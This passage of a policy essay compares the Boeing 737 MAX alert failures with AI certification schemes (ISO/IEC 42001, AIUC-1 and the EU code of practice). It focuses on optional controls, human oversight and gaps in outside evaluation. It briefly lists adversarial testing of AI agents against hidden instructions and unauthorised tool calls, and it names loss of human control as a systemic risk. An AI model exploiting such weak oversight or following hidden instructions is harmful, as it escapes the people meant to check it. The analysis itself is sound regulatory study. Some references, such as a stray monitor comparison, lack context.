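During the accident flight, the alert would probably have been less useful. It could have helped the pilots understand why the stick shaker was warning of a stall when the other instruments suggested otherwise. But the alert was never meant to prompt a specific action, the pilots had no procedure for a false angle-of-attack reading, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals and the training.

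The lack of an alert could also mislead pilots who had flown older 737s. They would expect to see one if the sensors disagreed, so they could reasonably take its absence as evidence that the sensors were fine. In this respect, a broken alert that pilots think works is worse than knowing they have no alert.

KNKT listed the missing alert fifth among nine contributing factors, which it defined as things that, if removed, would have made the accident less likely or less severe. The list is in chronological order, so the alert's position doesn't indicate its importance.

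### The second crash

The missing alert probably mattered less on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The left sensor's readings went wrong about ten seconds after the pilots raised the nose for take-off, so maintenance staff could not have acted on an alert from an earlier flight. Boeing and the FAA had also warned airlines after the first crash that a false reading could cause the plane to push its nose down.

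According to the cockpit transcript in the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the stick shaker started at 05:38:43. A working alert might have appeared about ten seconds later, roughly a minute before MCAS first acted. In that minute, the alert could have helped the pilots realise that the stall warning was false, and perhaps stop trying to engage the autopilot.

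At 05:40:37, however, the first officer confirmed that he had cut power to the tail motor, the same step that had saved the earlier Lion Air flight. By then the tail was badly out of position. He could not turn the hand wheel that moves it, and knowing that a sensor had failed would not have helped him do so.

The Ethiopian investigators nevertheless listed the missing alert as a contributing factor, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. They said the probable cause was MCAS's repeated nose-down commands, which followed false sensor data. The US National Transportation Safety Board contested their report two days after its release.

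### How Boeing's view differs from the investigators'

Boeing maintained that the alert provided "supplemental information only" and that nobody had ever considered it a safety feature on commercial jets. An FAA review board found in February 2019 that the alert's absence did not make the aircraft unsafe. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure did not challenge this classification and accepted that Boeing's actions "may not have directly jeopardized the safety of any aircraft". But it concluded that a working alert could have pointed the crew on the flight to Jakarta, and then the maintenance staff, to the faulty sensor.

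These positions are compatible. Boeing and the FAA were deciding whether pilots could fly safely without the alert, assuming the rest of the aircraft and its crew performed as expected. The accident investigators were examining flights where that assumption had failed and an extra clue might have helped. Boeing itself told the committee that the alert would help crews understand the effects of an undetected sensor failure.

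Boeing's 2017 decision also depended on how well the company understood those effects. A false reading was more dangerous on the MAX than on earlier 737s because it could activate MCAS. Michael Teal, the programme's chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

### The larger failures in MCAS

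A working alert would not have stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly to an unwanted activation within three seconds. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic".

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as a "major" failure, which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It therefore did not have to do the more rigorous analysis that could have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor. Boeing also got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, arguing that pilots would hardly ever encounter it.

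MCAS did most to cause the crashes, but according to KNKT, its single-sensor design "met all certification requirements" given Boeing's mistaken assumptions about pilots. The alert was less important, and the safety regulations did not require it. But Boeing had made it part of the approved design, so every MAX had to have a working one, as the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, confirmed in July 2019. Boeing had therefore broken the rules on the alert. If every alert had worked, every aircraft would have matched its certificate on this point but still had the same dangerous software.

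As of its September 2020 report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure knew of no FAA action to punish Boeing over the alert. The committee was more concerned that a "compliant airplane" had two crashes in less than five months, and it took this as clear evidence that the regulatory system needed repair.

### What had to change before the aircraft flew again

Regulators allowed the MAX to return to service in late 2020, after changes to the aircraft, pilot training and oversight, according to AirInsight. That November, the FAA ordered airlines to install new flight-control and display software and to test the angle-of-attack sensors. It also required pilots to train in a simulator, which Boeing had worked hard to avoid when it was selling the MAX.

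The new flight-control software compares both sensors, and MCAS does not activate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The 21-degree error on the Lion Air aircraft would have kept it off. MCAS can also activate only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. These changes do more for safety than the alert could, because they prevent the dangerous response to a false reading without relying on a pilot to notice a message.

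The display software let the alert work without the dial. In *737 MAX Updates* (2019), Boeing promised a working alert on all new MAX aircraft and a way for existing customers to activate it on theirs. The dial remained optional, but another page of *737 MAX Updates* said that customers would no longer pay extra for it.

Congress also responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

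### Why passengers could not protect themselves

A monitor without Adaptive-Sync still works at a fixed refresh rate, and a disappointed owner can return it or buy another. The Dell customer had chosen the monitor and could ask the maker what it did. The passengers on Lion Air flight 610 had no say in how the airline equipped its aircraft and couldn't tell whether the alert worked. The pilots couldn't tell either, and their manual described the alert as if it did.

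Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines had both declined the dial, which commercial pilots seldom used, without knowing that they would lose a safety alert as well, so they hadn't really chosen to fly without the alert. An accurate feature list would have helped the airlines and their pilots, but it would have done little for passengers, who don't normally see an aircraft's specifications and could do nothing about a faulty sensor in flight. Passengers depended on Boeing to report the fault in the alert and on the FAA to insist on a repair, but the FAA still didn't know about the fault when the first crash happened, more than a year after Boeing learned of it.

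## ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1: AI certificates with controls that may be left out

A company buying an AI system to answer customers' questions can try it first, but will learn little from a trial about how the system behaves under attack or how carefully the developer manages risks. Like the airlines that bought the 737 MAX, the company has to rely partly on other people's checks, and a certificate is a convenient summary of them.

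AI vendors can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and to AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents launched in 2025. AI agents are systems that can take actions, such as issuing a refund, as well as produce text. Both standards let a vendor leave out some safeguards and still get the certificate.

### Choosing controls under ISO/IEC 42001

The main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 set requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation handles AI. Every certified organisation has to meet them. Annex A of the standard lists more specific controls, and the organisation works out which of these apply to it. GoAudits' *ISO 42001 Checklist* describes the process under clause 6, which deals with planning:

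1. The organisation defines its risk criteria, such as how much potential for bias it will tolerate.
2. It assesses every AI system in scope and records each risk in a register, with a named owner.
3. It decides how to treat each risk and documents the reasons.
4. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the Annex A controls that apply and justifies what it has included and excluded.

The statement of applicability resembles a telecommunications supplier's list of options, but also includes reasons. Those reasons are sound only if the risk assessment is, and HHS's audits found that few US hospitals and insurers had assessed their risks properly.

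Suppose two developers sell chatbots to banks. One builds on another firm's model and applies the controls on suppliers. The other trains its own model and sensibly excludes those controls because it has no supplier to manage. But it also excludes a control on telling customers about incidents, saying that its contracts already cover the subject. A bank might think this a poor reason, but it couldn't tell from the certificate alone that the developer had excluded anything. It should also ask for the statement of applicability, where the developer explains its exclusions.

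According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, an accredited certification body audits the organisation in two stages. It first reviews the documents and the design of the management system, then evaluates how well the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

### Why a certified developer can release an unsafe model

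An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how the developer manages risk and does not have to test the model. *AIUC-1 Explained*, an article by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, notes that the standard includes no technical testing.

Suppose one developer will release a medical chatbot if no more than 3% of its answers in testing are dangerous, and another sets the limit at 0.1%. If tests of the same chatbot find 2%, the first developer would release it and the second would hold it back. Both would have followed a documented process, and both could hold the certificate. An auditor might question a limit as lax as 3%, but a buyer couldn't learn the limit from the certificate. NTIA's complaint about standards that set no limit on risk applies here too.

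A valid certificate can also be older than the model a company is selling, because certificates last three years and a developer may release several models in that time. The standard partly addresses this by requiring the organisation to update its risk assessments when a system changes significantly. But an auditor who visits once a year may not see the new assessment until long after the release.

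The certificate still has some value, because a developer that keeps a risk register and has to show it to an outsider every year will probably miss fewer risks than one that has never listed them. Preferring the certified developer is reasonable if the two are otherwise alike, as long as nobody mistakes the certificate for a test result.

### What AIUC-1 leaves optional

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the product. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a venture-backed startup that also has an insurance business. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, explains that ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation governs AI as a whole, while AIUC-1 assesses a particular agent in use. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited to audit against its standard.

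In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, Limebear counts 51 requirements and 130 more detailed controls, of which 65 are mandatory and 65 optional, depending on what the agent does. Limebear writes for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate. AIUC published the text of its July 2026 release with its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. That text also has 51 active requirements, but it leaves out the mandatory and optional labels, which AIUC keeps in its online registry.

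The submission does identify five whole requirements as optional:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| C007 | Alerts that flag high-risk outputs for a person to review |
| C008 | Monitoring of the agent across categories of risk |
| C009 | Ways for users to give feedback and intervene, for example by pausing or stopping the agent |
| E013 | A quality management system |
| E017 | A transparency policy and documents describing the system |

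AIUC also treats human approval of sensitive tool calls as a supplemental control. (A tool call is an agent's use of other software, such as a payment system.) An agent that issues refunds could therefore hold the certificate even if nobody approves large refunds, nobody reviews its riskiest answers, and customers can't stop it halfway through a mistake.

Such an agent would still need other protections, including those in requirement D003, which covers unsafe tool calls. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026), from a company that sells compliance software, lists D003 as mandatory. The requirement's controls include a list of approved functions and caps on transactions, so the agent might refund the wrong customer $50 but not $50,000.

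Human involvement can reasonably be optional for some agents. A chatbot that only looks up opening hours doesn't need anyone to approve its answers, and the customer can close the window. The case for an option is much weaker when the agent can move money. AIUC-1 already has requirements that apply only to agents with certain capabilities, such as generating speech or code. It could likewise require a human check on any agent that can make payments above a set amount.

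AIUC seems to accept part of this argument. It recommended to the FSB that staff at financial institutions be able to pause an agent or revoke its permissions, and that this ability be tested. This doesn't contradict AIUC-1, whose optional requirement is mainly about users and whose mandatory plans for handling failures mention freezing the system as an example. But a bank can't assume from the certificate that a vendor has done what AIUC recommends for banks.

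The wording of AIUC-1 could also confuse an engineer used to ISO standards, where a "should" is only a recommendation. AIUC sorts the controls under each requirement into "shoulds" and "mays". The supplemental controls it names in its advice on human oversight are all "mays", which suggests that the "shoulds" are binding whenever the requirement applies.

### The tests an agent has to take

Six requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. The testers look for:

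- weaknesses to adversarial inputs, such as instructions that an attacker hides in a web page for the agent to read
- harmful outputs, including offensive content and dangerous advice
- answers outside the agent's intended scope
- other high-risk outputs that the customer has defined
- hallucinations, meaning false statements that the agent presents as fact
- tool calls that the agent had no authority to make

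Aguardic lists the tests of hallucinations and tool calls as mandatory. Mindgard says AIUC-1 requires adversarial testing for security, safety and reliability. In its submission, AIUC does not describe any of the six as optional.

This is a big advantage over ISO/IEC 42001, because someone outside the company repeatedly tries to make the actual product fail. But the July text does not set a maximum failure rate. VESA published its limits for monitors, which let TFTCentral argue that they were too generous. Outsiders can't argue the same about AIUC-1 if they don't know how many hallucinations a certified agent may produce.

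It is also unclear what happens to an agent that fails a quarterly test. According to Mindgard, AIUC has not published a grace period or a procedure for fixing failures. A vendor must have its agent tested every quarter to keep its certificate valid for the full 12 months, but a customer who looks at the certificate in month ten will not see the latest results.

For the most serious risks, the vendor relies heavily on another company's tests. Requirement F002 covers catastrophic misuse, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The first control AIUC lists is a set of test results from the developer of the underlying model. Monitoring the agent's conversations for signs of weapons development is optional (a "may"). This is reasonable, since a firm that builds a booking assistant on somebody else's model is unlikely to employ experts in biological weapons. But a buyer then learns little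 from the certificate about these risks beyond what the model's developer has already reported.

### What ElevenLabs announced

ElevenLabs was the first voice AI company to get the certificate. Limebear reports that ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, "demonstrating robustness for enterprise deployment". That is far more tests than most customers could run themselves.

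The article gives neither the pass rate nor the optional controls that ElevenLabs chose. A 1% failure rate would mean 58 failures. A customer might not mind 58 slightly odd answers, but would mind very much if each failure exposed somebody's personal data. The customer therefore needs to know the results as well as the number of tests, which shows only how extensive the testing was.

A certified company receives a certificate, a badge for its marketing and an audit report with the full results. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the maker of a customer service agent, tells buyers to ask for the report because the certificate alone "does not tell the full story". They should check which product the certificate covers, which version of the standard was used, which controls the auditor reviewed and what the test results were. A buyer can probably work out from these details which options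 the vendor implemented, but not from the badge, which is an unqualified claim.

Certification can be quick. Companies that build agents on the ElevenLabs platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met, and the Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified its agent in four weeks, with less than two hours of engineering time to configure the tests. Low costs helped Adaptive-Sync spread, and they could do the same for AIUC-1. But needing so little engineering work is also a reason to read the report, because it could mean either that the platform had dealt with most of the risks or that the standard required little.

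### A standard that changes every quarter

AIUC revises the standard every three months, so the name "AIUC-1" does not refer to one fixed set of requirements. In March 2026, Aguardic counted 49 active requirements, after AIUC had merged two into others. The July release had 51, with the two additions covering leaks of passwords and other credentials, and security flaws in code that an agent writes. An agent certified in March and one certified in July could carry the same badge, although only the July auditor had to consider those two requirements.

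Frequent updates make sense for a technology that changes this fast. AIUC added controls for voice agents in January 2026 because vendors had begun to use such agents widely, whereas the US health data rules still treat encryption as they did in 2003.

But an update can also make a safeguard harder to see. AIUC merged a requirement about sharing transparency reports into E017, which the company described in July as optional. Within E017, the controls on sharing documents with outsiders are also optional ("may"). A vendor can decline the whole requirement, or adopt it and still not share the documents.

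### Zeltser's objections

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who teaches at the SANS Institute, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent". The vendor therefore decides what counts as an agent, which agent to certify, and which of its tools and data flows to include. *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, lists "organizational ambition" among the factors that affect the scope.

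A company with ten agents could certify only the most harmless one and put the badge on its home page. Sigman says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, but even if that is true, a buyer still has to check which agent the certificate covers. A definition would help a little. AIUC could add to its own standard the one it proposed for the FSB's glossary in July 2026.

Zeltser also worries that the vendor chooses its auditor. Auditors compete for repeat business, and Zeltser believes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used report on how software vendors protect data. An organisation that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also picks its own auditor, but outside bodies supervise the auditors. Three such bodies, for example, have accredited the certification company BSI for ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC accredits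 the AIUC-1 auditors itself.

Zeltser worries most about how many jobs AIUC does. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificate makes possible. According to Sigman, AIUC staff also help the vendor find and fill gaps in its safeguards before the tests. This probably makes the agents safer, but it also means AIUC tests agents it has helped to prepare.

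Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. An agency that was too strict risked losing the customer to a more lenient one. AIUC has no direct competitor for its own certificate, but a vendor that finds the process too demanding can skip certification.

In its submission to the FSB, AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance and says that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety. It also warns that relying on a small number of assurance providers could create false confidence. BSI, one of the firms that audit for AIUC-1, uses bolder language on its sales page, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, which says the certificate helps a company show that its agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment".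 A buyer is much more likely to read this page than a submission to a financial regulator.

### Would insurance losses keep AIUC strict?

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be careful. As Zeltser reports the argument, AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. Rating agencies, by contrast, did not insure the bonds they rated. A certifier that also pays for accidents should want strict tests and want to learn from each accident.

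How well this works depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. According to Mindgard, AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies, while a partner company issues them and pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may be higher when there are fewer losses.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor pays a $100,000 premium, from which AIUC receives a $15,000 commission and another $5,000 if claims stay low. If the agent's mistake then leads to a $1 million claim, the insurer pays the claim. AIUC loses the $5,000 but keeps its commission and anything it charged for certifying the agent. Any arrangement of this kind leaves the insurer with most of the loss. If such claims were frequent, the insurer would presumably raise its prices or end the partnership, and AIUC could lose a large part of its business. The founders' argument therefore has some force,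 although the discipline comes mainly from the insurer and may take years to have an effect.

It also covers only some agents and some harms. Insurance is a separate purchase, so AIUC loses no commission when an uninsured agent goes wrong. A person who follows bad advice from a chatbot and never discovers the error won't make a claim.

The founders' reply doesn't mention, however, that insurers have a reason to ask which optional controls a vendor has adopted. If agents that can make payments without human approval lead to more claims, insurers could charge their owners a higher premium, even though their certificates look the same as everyone else's. The premium would then reflect differences that the certificate doesn't show, but customers don't normally see what a vendor pays for insurance.

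### Legal credit for following a framework

A company's claim that it follows a voluntary AI framework can also help it in court. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey of US state laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act gives developers and deployers an affirmative defence if they comply with a recognised framework. An affirmative defence lets a defendant escape liability even if the accusation is correct, but the defendant normally has to prove that it applies.

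The law names the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. It also accepts other nationally or internationally recognised frameworks for managing AI risk.

States differ in how they use these documents:

- Colorado's AI Act, as first passed, required deployers to have a risk management programme that aligned with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something similar, and also gave them a defence for complying. A state working group later proposed removing the references to outside standards.
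- Montana requires companies that use AI in critical infrastructure to consider outside standards in managing the risks.
- California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they use such standards.
- A bill in Washington State would presume that a company conforms with the law if it follows NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

The Washington bill resembles the EU's presumption of conformity. But in the EU, the European Commission decides which standards earn that presumption and can exclude an option, as it did with passwords. In most of the state bills, according to Fryc, it isn't clear who decides which other standards qualify. One New York bill would let the state's attorney general decide. AIUC-1 might not count as a recognised framework, so a vendor that wanted the Texas defence would be safer using ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework.

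### What it means to comply with guidance

NIST wrote its framework as voluntary guidance that organisations adapt to their own needs, so it is hard to comply with in a strict sense, and nobody issues certificates for it. The framework sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Suppose Texas sues a company over its chatbot. The company has a written AI policy and has named the people responsible for it (govern). It has listed where it uses the chatbot and whom the chatbot could harm (map), and it has a procedure for handling complaints (manage). But it never tested the chatbot, because it judged the risk to be low (measure). The company argues that the framework lets organizations choose the parts that suit them and that it recorded its choice. The state replies that the company skipped one of the framework's four functions.

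The most sensible test for a court to apply is whether the company's choices were reasonable given what it knew about the risks. Requiring every item in the guidance would leave almost nobody with a defence, while accepting any choice the company had written down would give a defence to anyone with a good template. The reasonableness test is very close to the one used in an ordinary negligence case, so the framework would help the company organise its evidence but would not give it much certainty about the result.

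Lawmakers can avoid some of this uncertainty by naming the steps a company must take. Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would protect developers from some product liability claims. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system and send the state attorney general a data sheet that includes the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. The company with the untested chatbot would clearly not qualify. But the bills still refer to "industry best practices", so two developers could disagree about how much testing is enough.

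Even without a special statute, US courts often treat industry standards as evidence of what a careful company would do, but they don't treat compliance as conclusive. Fryc cites cases in which a manufacturer followed industry standards but could still face punitive damages, either because it had resisted a safer design to save money or because it knew about a remaining danger and failed to warn people. A vendor that knew its agent sometimes paid the wrong person, and still decided against the optional human approval, could be in a similar position. Its AIUC-1 certificate would be genuine, but the other side's lawyers would ask why it had left that control out.

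## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: signing by chapter and conditional duties

Texas gives companies that follow a recognised AI framework a defence in court. The European Union has tied its voluntary code of practice more closely to its law. Developers can sign all or part of the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Those that sign the safety chapter promise to have outsiders test their most advanced models, but they can skip this under certain conditions.

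The code covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, and the AI Act's duties for these models took effect on 2 August. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that the Commission could not enforce those duties until a year later, and that developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

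The code has three chapters:

- **Transparency** gives developers a form on which to document each model.
- **Copyright** helps them write the policy on EU copyright law that the Act requires.
- **Safety and security** describes how to manage "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause.

The code's transparency and copyright chapters are for every developer of a general-purpose model, while its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few that make the most advanced ones.

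### What a signature is worth in law

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties bind every developer that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) says that a developer signals its "intent to adhere" to the code by signing. A signature is therefore a promise about future conduct, not a compliance claim, and no independent body certifies that the developer has kept it.

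A developer that follows the code can use this to show that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance in other ways, according to its web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which also lists the signatories.

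This is less than a presumption of conformity, the benefit that the Commission refused to radio products whose users may go without a password. The AI Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards. Adherence to the code is only evidence, which the developer puts forward and the Commission's AI Office then weighs. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the text of the safety chapter, state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. (A presumption isn't conclusive either, since an authority can rebut it. The difference is that the authority then has to make its case first, whereas under the code the developer does.)

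In practice the gap may be fairly small. The AI Office would find it awkward to punish a developer for doing exactly what the Commission had called adequate. But it could more easily do so where the code relies on the developer's judgement, as the safety chapter often does.

### Who signed, who signed one chapter and who declined

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 signatories at the start, and the Commission gives no reason for the drop.

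xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission notes beside its name that it will have to show compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means". It could, for instance, write its own documentation for Grok instead of filling in the code's form, but the AI Office would then have to check that document against the Act without the form as a shortcut.

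Meta announced before the first list of signatories appeared that it would not sign, and it was still not on the list in September 2026. It has the same legal duties as other providers. It must document its general-purpose models, have a copyright policy, and assess and reduce the risks of any model advanced enough to fall under the stricter rules. Meta can do all of this, and even adopt measures from the code, without signing, so its refusal is not evidence that it breaks the law.

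| Developer | Chapters signed | What it can truthfully say | What it must show by other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | All three | "We have signed the code" | Nothing more, if they adhere to the code and the AI Office is satisfied |
| xAI | Safety and security | "We have signed the safety and security chapter" | Transparency and copyright |
| Meta | None | "We comply with the AI Act", if it does | Every duty that applies to its models |

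If xAI said only that it had "signed the EU code of practice", the claim would be ambiguous in the same way as an "HDMI 2.1" label on a monitor with none of the new features. Readers can resolve the ambiguity by checking the Commission's list, which names the chapter xAI signed.

Counting signed chapters is a poor way to compare developers. A small company with no advanced model can sign all three and never have to apply the safety chapter, while xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is by far the most demanding.

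Some developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list, and a reader can't tell from their absence whether they considered signing. If they offer general-purpose models in the EU, they are in the same legal position as Meta.

### What the safety and security chapter requires

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter in July 2025 as the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. It contains ten commitments. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory has to:

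1. adopt a safety framework, which explains how it assesses risks and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable
2. identify the model's systemic risks, always including four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation
3. analyse each risk through evaluations and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be
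4. decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and go ahead only if they are
5. put safeguards in place, and protect the model against theft
6. send the AI Office a Model Report with the results and its reasons for going ahead

After release, the developer must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents. It has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It must also make named parts of the company responsible for managing the risks.

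The code introduces its requirements with "Signatories will", where an ISO standard would use "shall". Many of these requirements are hard to verify. ISO and IEC do not let drafters use phrases like "sufficiently strong", but the code requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust" against attack and uses "appropriate" throughout. Each developer also sets its own limit on acceptable risk, as the holder of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does, but a signatory has to justify that limit to a regulator.

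### The clauses that relax it

Several duties in the chapter are conditional requirements, which fall away or shrink in certain circumstances.

| What a signatory may omit or reduce | Condition |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release, free access for outside evaluators afterwards, and a published summary of the Model Report | The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model |
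| Outside evaluation before release | The signatory searched early but failed to appoint a qualified evaluator |
| The whole commitment on protecting the model from theft | The model is less capable than at least one that anybody can download |
| A particular listed security measure | The signatory adopts an alternative that achieves the same objective |
| Detail in the Model Report | The signatory is a small or medium-sized firm, or slightly larger, and lacks the capacity |
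| Published summaries of the safety framework and Model Report | Publication isn't necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |

The security exemption has a reasonable basis, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than one they could download for free. As downloadable models improve, the exemption also covers more of the models that companies keep private, even if nobody amends the text.

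The rule on alternative security measures is close to what HHS's advisory committee wanted for US health data. A signatory may replace a listed measure but not simply drop it, and must explain in the Model Report how the replacement works.

Smaller firms get lighter paperwork and simpler internal arrangements. For instance, one board member can oversee the risks, while a larger company would be expected to have a committee. But the chapter does not exempt smaller firms from outside evaluation. It only invites them to ask the AI Office for support or resources.

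### When a signatory may skip outside evaluation

Under the general rule in Appendix 3.5, independent outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. An evaluator who depends on the developer for money or management does not count as independent. The developer has to provide adequate access, information and time, and the drafters suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

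#### The model resembles one already judged safe

A developer can skip the outside evaluation for a particular risk if the new model is no more dangerous in that respect than a "safe reference model". The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
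- The developer knows enough about its design, behaviour and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then has to pass a comparison with it:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
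- No known difference between the two models, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in the risk.

A developer might release a smaller, cheaper version of its best model that scores lower on everything. If the best model has already had a full outside evaluation, a second one would probably add little, and the exception lets the developer skip it. If a new flagship model is much better at biology, the developer could not use the exception for biological weapons but might still use it for manipulation, because the models are compared separately for each risk.

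The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, summarises this exception as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". The text requires less than proof, because the developer makes the comparison itself, using lightweight benchmarks and what it can reasonably foresee.

The rules for reference models could also let small gains add up without outside evaluation. A model released before July 2025, say model A, can be a reference model even if no outsider ever evaluated it. If model B scores about the same as A, it needs no outside evaluation either, and once B has passed its developer's own assessment and the AI Office has the report, B can be the reference for model C. If each model scored 2% higher than the last and the developer treated each gain as minor, the fifth successor would score about 10% higher than A (1.02^5 ≈ 1.10), and no outsider would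 have evaluated any of them. The developer has to allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and the AI Office could object at any step, but the appendix doesn't require the developer to compare the latest model with A.

If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to do the work it skipped.

#### No suitable evaluator can be found

The other exception applies when a developer searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifies the evaluators it has identified, but still fails to appoint one. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

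A 20-business-day call followed by a 20-business-day evaluation takes eight weeks. A developer in a hurry has a reason to start late, and the chapter doesn't define "early".

A developer also has some influence over who counts as qualified. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to access. A developer could propose a confidentiality agreement so strict that nobody would sign it, then report that its search for evaluators had failed. There is no evidence that any signatory has done this, but the appendix doesn't specify what terms or fee a developer must be willing to offer.

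This exception is narrower than the one for similar models because the developer must still give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. Outsiders should therefore get to test the model eventually, though the public will already be using it.

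#### Cases outside the two exceptions

A signatory sometimes doesn't need a new outside evaluation even when neither exception applies. It need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so it might be able to use an evaluation of the original model for an updated version.

The chapter requires the full assessment, which includes outside evaluation, "at least before placing the model on the market". A model that a company uses only internally has no such deadline, because it never goes on the market. Its developer has to run lighter tests throughout the model's life and do more if the results raise concerns, but the lighter tests don't have to involve outsiders.

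#### Who learns that the evaluation is missing

A signatory that uses no outside evaluator must explain in its Model Report how it met the conditions for one of the exceptions, and must give the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. This is a clear improvement on the US health data rules, which let a clinic keep its reasons on file.

If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The developer must state in the interim report whether outside evaluators influenced the decision to release, but can wait until the full report to explain why there were none.

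Customers may never learn the reasons, because a developer publishes only a summary of its Model Report, and needn't publish even that for a model that resembles a safe one. A bank that wants to build on a signatory's model can find the company's name on the Commission's list, but the list doesn't show whether outsiders evaluated that model, so the bank has to ask the developer.

### Is the flexibility justified?

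One reason is that methods of testing AI are changing quickly. Samwald and colleagues call finding the best ones "an evolving challenge" and want developers to be free to use better alternatives. The AI Office is still gathering ideas too. In November 2026 it invited experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents over an extended period (the European Commission's *Call for participants*). It asked what access the outsiders should have, how long they should stay and who should grade them. A detailed rule written in 2025 would probably have left this approach out.

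But changing methods don't justify going without evaluators, because evaluators can be left to choose how to test. The argument supports the chapter's vague wording on methods much better than it supports either exception.

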